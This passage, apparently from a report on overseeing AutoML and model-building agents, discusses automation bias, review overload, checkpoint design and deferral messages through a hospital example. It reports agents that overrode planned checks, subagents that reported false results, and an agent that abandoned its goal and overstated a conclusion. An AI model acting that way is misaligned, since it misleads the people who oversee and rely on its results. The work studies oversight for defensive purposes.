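People valued these tools for their speed. One user looked at 50 models when colleagues working by hand had managed two or three. Many used AutoML only to build prototypes and see whether a problem was worth more effort. Users can reasonably skip many questions about a prototype because little depends on it, but the hospital would need to ask those questions before putting such a model into service.

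Few users simply accepted the result. The rest checked the tools, restricted them and sometimes gave up on them. The last column of the table lists what each workaround can miss.

| Problem | What people did | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a model | Built another by hand and compared the two | A fault in the data that both models share |
| Doubt about new predictions | Compared them with an older model's | Faults the older model also has |
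| A slow or overcomplicated search | Limited the algorithms or settings | A good model outside the limits |
| Sensitive data | Removed columns or kept the data off the cloud | Unequal results between groups, if the column is gone |
| High stakes | Went back to building models by hand | Mistakes that the tool would have prevented |

One participant in Xin and colleagues' study used a commercial tool that produced a model with a reported accuracy of 94%, but the model did far worse when the team tried it. Inspecting it took a couple of hours and showed that its structure was very hard to use, and the participant eventually returned to manual work. Another participant found the tool's pipeline for a regression problem needlessly complicated, limited the search to one kind of linear model, and got a better result. Both caught the problem because they could build or test a model themselves.

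Comparing AutoML's results with an older model's is quicker but harder to interpret. A software engineer told Sun and colleagues that her company compares AutoML's credit scores with those of its existing model and suspects a problem if they differ a lot. A much better model would also produce very different scores, so a large gap is a reason to look closer but doesn't show which model is wrong.

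Masking data to protect privacy can remove the evidence a reviewer needs. One researcher in the same study said his company had already masked gender in the data he worked with. If the hospital masked gender, its data scientist could not discover that P8 misses two in five women with heart disease. Someone with access to the original data would have to check for this and report the results.

Six of the 16 people in Xin and colleagues' study went back to fully manual development for critical projects because they wanted more control and needed to justify their choices. Sun and colleagues heard similar reasons, including that a tool can't take responsibility for its mistakes. But manual work isn't automatically safer, since people who built models by hand in the AutoDS experiment made errors.

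Xin and colleagues report that the users they interviewed spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the tasks by hand. The work is tedious, but someone who has cleaned a medication column knows where its blanks are. If an agent prepares the data and later asks a person about that column, the person won't have that knowledge.

Spotting a problem is also easier than knowing how to fix it. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees thought a person can recognise a forecast that is clearly wrong, but another comment was that some analysts "wouldn't necessarily know what to do next", while a data scientist might. Sun and colleagues likewise found that experienced users devised more of their own checks, while people with less expertise relied on whatever the tool offered.

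Some of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees therefore wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. This would keep difficult questions away from people who can't answer them, but it could also shut out the ward staff, who know things about the data that data scientists don't. The hospital would do better to control who answers which question. Experts are also scarce. One interviewee said people with PhDs could always make better predictions than the analysts, but almost never had the time.

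### Automation bias

Even a person with the right knowledge may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of this tendency. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish automation bias from anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view.

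A wrong approval doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. To measure the effect of a recommendation, an experimenter needs a comparison group that decides without one. If 70% of reviewers would drop the leaking medication code without a recommendation, but only 50% do so when the system recommends keeping it, the recommendation lowers the share who decide correctly by 20 percentage points. The 30% who would be wrong even without a recommendation need better evidence or more expertise.

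De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that call workers at a child-welfare hotline often overrode the computed risk scores they saw when those scores were erroneous. Yuen (2026), in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, cites the study for the claims that people may follow a machine blindly instead of using other information, and that having a person in the loop helps guard against the machine's errors. Both claims are consistent with the finding, since the workers may not have overridden every erroneous score.

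The workers probably succeeded partly because they had evidence of their own. Someone who takes a call hears things that may not be in the records used to calculate a score. A data scientist who sees only P8's validation score has no such independent evidence, because the leak that spoiled the model also raised the score.

Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of much less critical behaviour. People have mistaken a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents have treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption would fail badly in the hospital, because the code that trains P8 on a leaking column works as written and would pass every ordinary software test.

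These cases differ too much to give a single rate of automation bias that a designer could apply to model building. But they suggest giving reviewers information that doesn't come from the model, such as a description of how staff enter the code.

Motivation may also matter. Yuen cites Li and Fan (2026), who found that giving people incentives to evaluate and correct an algorithm's predictions reduced bias without reducing accuracy. Yuen also cites Korowicz and Thommes (2025), who found that letting people choose a model didn't significantly change how much they relied on its advice. Letting data scientists pick the pipeline therefore won't necessarily make them examine it more critically.

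### More work than reviewers can read

Careful review takes time, and automation can add work to review faster than it frees people to review it. Software development is an early example. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before they are merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a company panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

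Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The load per reviewer also doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. Approvals without comments roughly doubled.

At those rates, a team that used to submit 100 pull requests now submits 200. People review 136 of them, up from 89, but the number that no person reviews also rises, from 11 to 64.

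The usual warning signs did not appear. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and the rate of later fixes was also flat. When He and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, their estimate of AI's effect on output barely changed, which suggests that reviewers didn't start rejecting many more pull requests.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence about code quality, because reviewers who had become less strict could approve worse code at the same rate. The share of changes later undone is better evidence because it reflects what happened after the merge. It does count against an obvious collapse in quality, but developers only undo changes when they notice a fault.

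Suppose that 10% of changes contain a fault and reviewers catch 60% of these, so 4% of all changes get through with a fault. If developers later notice half of those, they undo 2% of all changes. Now suppose that busier reviewers catch only 40%, so 6% get through, and developers with more code to look after notice only a third of those. They still undo 2% of all changes, but the share with an undiscovered fault has doubled from 2% to 4%. The flat rates don't show whether this happened at the company.

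Faults in machine learning can take longer to surface than faults in ordinary software, such as a broken payment page, which users soon complain about. A model affected by data leakage keeps producing plausible predictions, and the hospital would discover the fault only when it compared them with later diagnoses. A low rate of withdrawn models would therefore be even less reassuring.

He and colleagues studied a single company that was keen on AI and set no spending limits on the tools, so they regard the effects as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which makes the size of its effect on output uncertain. A hospital that builds five models a year has far fewer final products to review, but an agent can run hundreds of experiments for each model, so a reviewer who wants to know how the agent arrived at P8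 may have a similar amount of material to check.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads. Besides the volume of reviews, they complained of larger and poorer pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little care with their own work. Reviewers would have less to do if authors checked an agent's work before submitting it, but a target that counts merged pull requests gives authors little reason to do so.

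StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while others insist that people stay accountable at every step. Neither rule fits model building well. Software can confirm every time, without tiring, that no patient number appears in both the training and the test data, but a person still has to ask what the target column means.

### Whether oversight wears away skill

Mitchell and colleagues make the more worrying claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on Bainbridge (1983), who called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the work, but still has to handle the rare and difficult cases, which need the most skill.

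AI agents may also create a feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system did well, both in training and in evaluation, but a tired person may approve anything that reads smoothly. If training rewards those approvals, the next version will produce confident summaries that are even easier to approve, and people will examine them even less.

The paper's evidence is narrower than its conclusion. It cites studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker skills, less vigilance and less critical thinking, along with reports from developers who struggle to stay attentive while supervising agents. It also cites early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but these do not show that a data scientist will overlook a column that leaks the target.

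Mitchell and colleagues argue that current ways of building and deploying agents harm oversight in general, and that the needs of overseers deserve the same priority as an agent's capabilities. Their position paper has no experiment of its own and presents the feedback loop as a possibility. A direct test would randomly assign data scientists to work with or without agents for six months, and have both groups look for comparable sets of planted faults before and after.

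They answer three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, and that well-aligned agents won't need much oversight. They partly accept the objection about tools, but reply that explanations depend on capacities that heavy AI use erodes, and that an interface alone can't fix the fatigue of long sessions.

The best reply to them extends the point about tools by arguing that not every skill is worth keeping. If software reliably separates training data from test data, the hospital loses little when its data scientist forgets how to do it by hand. People were unreliable at such tasks even before agents existed, as the hundreds of published studies with leakage show. Several of Xin and colleagues' interviewees even learned about algorithms and model designs by inspecting what AutoML had tried. On this view, the right measure is whether a person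 and an agent together miss more faults than the person would alone.

This reply works for checks that software can take over, but not for the judgement people still have to supply. People learn from handling data to recognise when a score is too good to be true, or that staff may fill in a column late. If they handle less of it, automatic checks won't preserve that experience, and new data scientists may never acquire it.

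Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that people regularly do the task without AI. The hospital's data scientist could build one simple model by hand every few months, starting from the raw table. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who finds four out of ten has an estimated detection rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Ten planted errors are thus enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 90%, but not from one who catches 60%. Somebody also has to remove the planted errors before the model goes into service.

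When reviewers take less time but approve at the same rate, this can be another sign of fading attention, although people also get faster as they learn a system. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to measure performance. Reviewers might then leave the window open longer without reading more carefully.

### What a deferral message should contain

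A busy person needs a question they can answer quickly and correctly. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees wanted AutoML tools to state what the user is about to do and what effect it will have. A deferral message also has to work when the recipient is away or doesn't know the answer. After its first search, the hospital's system might send this message to the head nurse, with a copy to the data scientist:

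| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Do staff enter the medication code before or after the diagnosis? The model can use the code only if they enter it before. |
| Options | Before: keep the column. After: remove it and every feature built from it. Don't know, or it varies: pass the question to the data scientist. |
| Evidence | The code is blank for 91 of 130 healthy patients and 11 of 110 ill ones. The best model gets 204 of 240 patients right with the code and 190 without it. If staff enter the code after the diagnosis, the 204 is misleading. |
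| Deadline | 6 p.m. today, when a longer search starts. |
| If nobody answers | The search runs without the column, and the final report lists the question as open. |

The nurse can answer the message with a fact about the ward, and the system can work out what follows from it. Answering "Drop this column?" would require a judgement about machine learning, which the nurse has no reason to be good at. The "don't know" option also matters, because someone who has to choose between "before" and "after" may guess, and the system would record the guess as expert knowledge.

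The message also leaves out the system's recommendation. To prevent anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their view before they see the agent's recommendation. This conflicts with what users want. In Wang and colleagues' survey, people rated information about the system's confidence as extremely important for most stages. The system could show its recommendation and confidence after the nurse has answered, and keep both answers if the nurse changes theirs. The extra step takes time and may annoy people, so it suits decisions where an error would be serious.

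The system should set the deadline for when waiting starts to cause problems, and include in the message what will happen then. If deadlines are arbitrary and nothing happens when people miss them, people will learn to ignore them. The nurse needs enough time to see the message during a shift, so the system should send it as soon as it detects the pattern of blanks and work on the other 12 columns in the meantime.

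If nobody answers a question, the system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Using the losses from the cost rule and an even chance that the code leaks, the expected loss is 10 for dropping the column and 50 for keeping it. Dropping the column is also easy to reverse, since the system can restore it and repeat the search if the nurse replies the next day.

The system should never treat silence as approval. If it carried out its own recommendation whenever nobody replied, an unread message would have the same effect as a careless click to approve. This matters most for decisions about replacing the model in service. If nobody replies, the old model should keep running and the decision should go to a named deputy, so that the hospital doesn't have to wait for its data scientist to return from holiday.

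## Where to place checkpoints in agents that build models

The hospital's search system asks about one column in a table that people prepared, for a target that people chose. A model-building agent may make those decisions itself. It can pick the question, write the code to answer it and interpret the results, so a single mistake can affect all three.

Suppose the hospital tells an agent to find out how much P8 depends on the medication code. The agent writes a program to train P8 with and without the code. The program deletes the column from a copy of the table but trains both models on the original. Both get 204 patients right, so the agent concludes that the code adds nothing, leaves it in and writes a report. The conclusion is wrong, even though every number in the report is real. Classical AutoML software rarely fails this way, because its developers wrote and tested the step that drops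 a column, and it leaves the conclusions to the user.

A checkpoint works best where a fault is still visible. Someone who sees the two scores right after the comparison may find it odd that they are identical, but someone who reads only the report has little reason to doubt it. An agent can't have many checkpoints, because a person who has to approve every step must sit through the whole run.

### Seven schedules for one agent

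*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. Users choose how often it stops. In CoPilot mode, a person steps in at six of the stages.

| Phase | Stages | Where CoPilot stops |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1–8: set a goal, break the problem down, search and screen the literature, combine the findings, propose hypotheses | 5 (which papers to keep) and 8 (which hypotheses to test) |
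| Experimentation | 9–15: design the experiments, write the code, plan computing time, run, repair, analyse, decide what to do next | 9 (the design) and 14 (the analysis) |
| Writing | 16–23: outline, draft, review, revise, check quality, store lessons, export, verify citations | 17 (the draft) and 20 (final quality) |

At stage 15 the agent chooses whether to write up its results, refine the experiment or return to the hypotheses. The paper's six CoPilot checkpoints don't include this choice, but AutoResearchClaw's manual, the *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, lists it as needing approval. According to the guide, a run typically takes 30 to 60 minutes of a person's time and two to four hours of unattended work.

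Liu and colleagues ran seven modes on ten machine-learning topics and scored each paper from 1 to 10, counting a score of at least 5 as acceptance. Their acceptance rates leave out invalid runs, most of which stopped before producing a draft. The last column of the table counts accepted papers over all ten topics.

| Mode | Stages with human input | Valid runs | Mean score | Accepted, share of valid runs | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
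|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | The ends of eight phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

CoPilot still leads when the invalid runs count, but by less. It has two more accepted papers than Step-by-Step, but with ten topics that difference could easily be due to chance. Its five-paper lead over Full-Auto is firmer, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time if the runs were independent. The gap in mean scores between CoPilot and Step-by-Step also narrows. If each invalid run received the lowest score of 1, CoPilot's mean would fall to 6.0, while Step-by-Step's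 would stay at 5.2.

The two half-schedules suggest why CoPilot did well. Early human input keeps the experiment feasible; on one topic, it cut a plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late input keeps the claims within what the results support, but it can't supply missing results, and Post-Experiment had the fewest valid runs. Each half alone led to one more accepted paper than Full-Auto, and the two together led to five more.

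Step-by-Step's result is harder to explain. It covers all six of CoPilot's stages and others, and Liu and colleagues gave each mode the same input at the stages that mode covers. They suggest that approvals at the other stages "add noise without information", but they didn't test this. CoPilot also had SmartPause, a feature that can add pauses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing six stages.

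### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison used scripted interventions instead of live reviewers, so it measures the effect of prepared expert advice at each stage. Real reviewers can tire after repeated approvals, or misread the design and give bad advice, so Step-by-Step and CoPilot might both do worse with them than they did here.

The paper's intervention counts are also inconsistent. The text reports 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, while the results table lists 6 and 23. Extra pauses and repeated stages might account for the difference, but Liu and colleagues don't explain it. They also call Gate-Only the only mode with ten valid runs, although their table lists ten for Step-by-Step too.

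The score is a weaker measure than an outside reviewer's verdict. In the one case that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, it comes from the agent's own quality check at stage 20. A separate experiment with unattended runs shows how such a score can mislead. When Liu and colleagues switched off the software that checks each number in a paper against the experiment's records, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

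That experiment also provides a baseline for the value of human input. Each unattended configuration ran three times per topic, and only the best-scoring paper counted. Under this rule, the complete system finished all ten papers with a mean score of 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step reached in single runs, though only three papers were accepted. Picking the best of three inflates the score somewhat, but a run costs only 3 to 15 dollars, so a team should check whether its reviewers add more than two extra runs would.

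### A warning that couldn't stop the work

The detailed case concerns cross-validation, the method of scoring a model on left-out folds, which the hospital also uses. The agent had to compare cross-validation strategies for small datasets. In the unattended run, it planned eight strategies and measured the error in each one's estimates. The measured error was exactly zero, with no variance, for all eight.

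One automatic check flagged the conditions as identical and another warned of zero variance, but the run continued to a finished paper. The check for invented numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. Only the quality check at stage 20 gave the paper a failing score of 4, after the agent had spent time and money on analysis, writing and revision.

In the CoPilot run, the scripted guidance included instructions to verify that the strategies gave different results and that the slowest one would fit the time budget. The agent then reported different results for nine strategies, stated its limitations and scored 8. The guidance included the check that the experiment needed, but a live reviewer might not have thought of it. A simple rule that stopped the unattended run at the zero-variance warning would not have required anyone to think of that check.

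A warning counts as a deferral only if it can stop the work. Otherwise it is a log entry that someone may read after the paper is finished. Likewise, if a check finds that P8 got identical results with and without the medication code, the hospital's agent has to stop before writing its report so that a person can investigate.

The case for stopping a run is strongest when a warning means that the results can't be used to answer the question. For example, if P8 and a version without its most important column make the same prediction for every patient, a bug is by far the most likely cause, and any further work depends on the faulty comparison. A tie alone shouldn't stop a run, because two pipelines often tie on 240 patients and a system that stopped each time would soon annoy its users.

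AutoResearchClaw has one check that can stop a run. At stage 17, it blocks drafting of the paper if the experiments produced no usable measurements, and 11 of the 13 invalid runs ended there. Some lacked a software library or couldn't load a dataset, while others had a design too large for their budget. A person could have fixed a missing library in minutes. Liu and colleagues consider the block correct but propose replacing it with a draft that states the cause in its header. That would turn the agent's most effective stop into another warning. It would be better to keep the stop and send its cause to someone who can fix it.

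EurekaClaw's *Gate Mode and Human Review* describes such a rule for an agent that writes mathematical proofs. In automatic mode, the agent normally shows a summary after each stage and continues, but it stops for human review if it has failed to verify a lemma, an intermediate step of the proof. This kind of rule is easier to set in mathematics, where one unverified step can invalidate the proof. In model building, somebody has to decide in advance which warnings are serious enough to stop the agent.

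### How SmartPause could learn to stop asking

SmartPause is meant to ask only when a question is worth the interruption. It estimates the agent's uncertainty at each stage and pauses if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which depends on the user's past decisions. It pauses more readily at stages where the user often overrules the agent and lets a stage run if the user nearly always approves it. According to the guide, SmartPause also considers the quality of the output and the importance of the stage, adapts after five or more runs, and in future runs automatically approves stages the user has always approved.

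This depends on people approving only what they have checked, because the record doesn't show whether a reviewer spent an hour on the design or pressed a key without reading it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, warns of "confirmation fatigue" when people have to click "OK" every few steps. Approvals given this way would still lead SmartPause to treat the stage as safe.

Suppose one experiment design in five is faulty and the system stops asking after five approvals in a row. The table compares a careful reviewer with a tired one.

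| | Careful reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty designs caught | 75% | 10% |
| Sound designs rejected | 5% | 0% |
| Chance of approving the first five designs | 35% | 90% |
| Share of all designs that are faulty and get through, while the system asks | 5% | 18% |
| The same share after it stops asking | 20% | 20% |

The tired reviewer is much more likely to make the system stop requesting reviews, but a careful one may do so too, by happening to find no fault in five designs. The hospital loses more in the second case, because the careful reviewer had been catching most of the faulty designs. If colleagues share one record, a tired reviewer's approvals could also stop requests from reaching a careful successor. The mistake tends to last because, once the system stops requesting reviews of a stage, it collects no further approvals or rejections there that could reveal the error.

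Five approvals are far too few to establish that a stage is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one design in twenty is faulty takes 59 approvals in a row if the reviewer never misses a fault, and 79 if the reviewer catches three quarters of faults. These figures also assume that future projects resemble past ones. Five good designs for tables without a suspicious column are weak evidence that the design for a table containing the medication code will be good.

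SmartPause also depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be low when the agent is wrong. For example, an agent that has just measured the same score twice may estimate little uncertainty about whether a column is harmless. Liu and colleagues didn't test SmartPause separately. Their experiment on removing single components used unattended runs, in which no human was available to respond to a pause. Their scripted interventions couldn't show how SmartPause adapts to real people's habits.

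Several changes would make such learning safer. The system could still ask the reviewer in a random sample of runs, say one in five, to collect evidence about stages it has classified as safe. It could count an approval only if the reviewer had recently caught a planted error, or wait for later results to show whether the approved design was sound. Some checkpoints, such as the choice of target, should stay fixed regardless of the record.

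The record should also identify who approved each stage. According to the guide, other AI agents can approve stages in place of a person. That may be useful for routine checks, but if SmartPause counted an agent's approvals as the user's, it could stop asking the user about work that no person had reviewed. By default, AutoResearchClaw waits 24 hours for an answer and doesn't treat silence as approval, though users can change this setting.

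### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Users of coding agents make a similar change as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

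Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and some users may only have been slow to change the default setting, which requires approval of each action. The data also don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

Claude Code also asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The table lists the most common reasons for Claude's questions and for people's interruptions, as classified by Claude.

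| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
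| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, some of which the agent could perhaps have asked for earlier. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly concern software engineering.

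Watching an agent and interrupting it works better for software than for model building. A developer may notice that an agent is editing the wrong file. A data scientist who watches an agent train P8 sees a sensible command and a rising score, but the screen doesn't show when staff enter the medication code. The data scientist can learn that only by asking the ward, so a model-building project can't rely on interruptions alone.

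Permission checks have the same limit. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to block risky actions and usually lets the agent find a safer way. By the company's own early count, the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that use the classifier. The classifier can spare people many needless approvals, but it would have no reason to stop an agent from training a model on a leaking column, because that isn't a risky command.

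### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom than most model-building projects would. They had an agent work for six days on the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers, with $3,000 for the language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments. One question concerned the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives have changed from those it learned from. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

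The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' early ideas reasonable. The problem was that the agents later dropped those ideas on the basis of small or artificial tests.

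Two checks could have prevented this, but neither could stop the work. The agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent (a helper that the main agent calls) could overrule this by rating the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A subagent that saw only the paper also reviewed the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

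The automatic reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed serious and minor ones together, and the agents treated them as equally important. A person who read the same reviews might have seen that the whole approach was in doubt. The agreement with the experts doesn't prove that an automatic reviewer can distinguish good research from bad, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

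The agent working on changed data also altered its question. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". The hospital's agent could do the same if it failed to build a model that works for women. After a few attempts, it might report that the 13 columns can't predict heart disease in women, although it had only shown that its own attempts failed.

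Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent had reported false results. Checks for fabricated numbers would not have helped with these failures. The agents needed someone to decide whether to keep going, and CoPilot's checkpoints leave out that decision, which comes at stage 15. Kirgis and colleagues didn't run a version with human help, so it is unknown how much a timely decision would have improved the papers.

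A repeat of one of the projects used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different surrounding program. That agent made many of the same mistakes, but it spent its 3,000 dollars in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The Opus agents had used less than half of their budgets. AutoResearchClaw can pause when a run has spent 50%, 80% and 100% of its budget. A pause at 50% would have let a person redirect the GPT-5.6 agent in time, but the Opus agents would never have reached it. A budget checkpoint should therefore also depend on the time elapsed.

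Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Some of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Newer models may do better. Still, the results fit the division of work in a hospital project. Building P8 is mostly engineering, but deciding what it should predict and whether the evidence is good enough takes judgement.

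### What the laboratories measure about themselves

AI companies let their agents work on real research under supervision, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

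The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks failed despite help or because nobody intervened. It also doesn't separate cases where the agent asked for help from cases where a person noticed a mistake. Where to place checkpoints depends more on when and why people intervened, which the figure doesn't show, than on the total. If most interventions corrected the goal in the first hour, an early checkpoint could replace many of them, but a small set of fixed checkpoints wouldn't do so if the interventions were scattered across the eight hours.

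In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The figure comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, which tracks who leads the work, so it could rise regardless of how many serious errors supervisors catch.

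METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed another Anthropic document, the company's February risk report, and its findings give a reason for caution. The report drew on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's model. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response. The index is a different measure, but it would benefit from the same kind of outside check.

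### Testing whether an agent asks

Benchmarks that test whether agents ask questions remove a piece of information from a task and record what the agent does. *LHAW* does this, as do the office-work sessions in which Gulati and colleagues measured how often agents asked at least one question. That rate is hard to judge unless the agent is also tested on the complete versions of the same tasks. An agent that asks in 60% of incomplete tasks and 5% of complete ones is much more useful than one that asks in 80% and 75%, because the second agent asks almost as often when nothing is missing.

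Neither set of tasks was designed for model building, where the missing fact often concerns how people recorded the data. A benchmark could give the agent the hospital's table in two versions, one with documentation that states when staff enter the medication code and one with documentation that omits this. A good agent reads the documentation, asks only if the timing is missing, and asks before it builds features from the column. The benchmark should also check that the agent uses the answer, since an agent could ask, learn that staff enter the code after the diagnosis, and still leave the column in.

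The experimenters should also test the agent on faults that arise during its own work. They could plant a bug that makes two different experiments return identical results, then record whether the agent investigates, stops to ask for help or writes up the result. This would test for the failure that AutoResearchClaw's checks detected but didn't prevent.

### Five checkpoints for the hospital's agent

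The evidence so far supports a few checkpoints, some fixed and others triggered by a warning. Nobody has tested the following set as a whole.

| Checkpoint | What a person decides | When the agent must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first experiment | The question, target, metric and permitted data | Always |
| After a small trial run | Whether the planned comparison can answer the question | If results are identical, have no variance or look implausibly good |
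| When an approach fails | Whether to try another approach, change the question or end the project | Before the agent abandons its original goal, or after two reviews with the same basic objection |
| Before the final report | Whether the claims follow from the results | Always |
| Before the model goes into service | Whether to use it, and for which patients | Always |

The trial run takes little compute and can catch mistakes in the agent's code. In the hospital, the agent could first train P8 with and without the medication code on a single fold and compare the predictions for all 48 patients in that fold. If the predictions are identical, the agent should look for a bug and repeat the comparison. If they are still identical, it should stop and show the code and both sets of predictions to the data scientist.

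The agent must not be able to dismiss a warning that requires it to stop, and any subagent it calls should not be able to either. The program that runs the agent should enforce the stop and resume the agent only after an authorised person has answered.

A prototype that no patient will depend on may need only the checkpoint before the first experiment and the automatic stop after the trial run. If the hospital later decides to put the prototype into service, it should complete the other checkpoints first.
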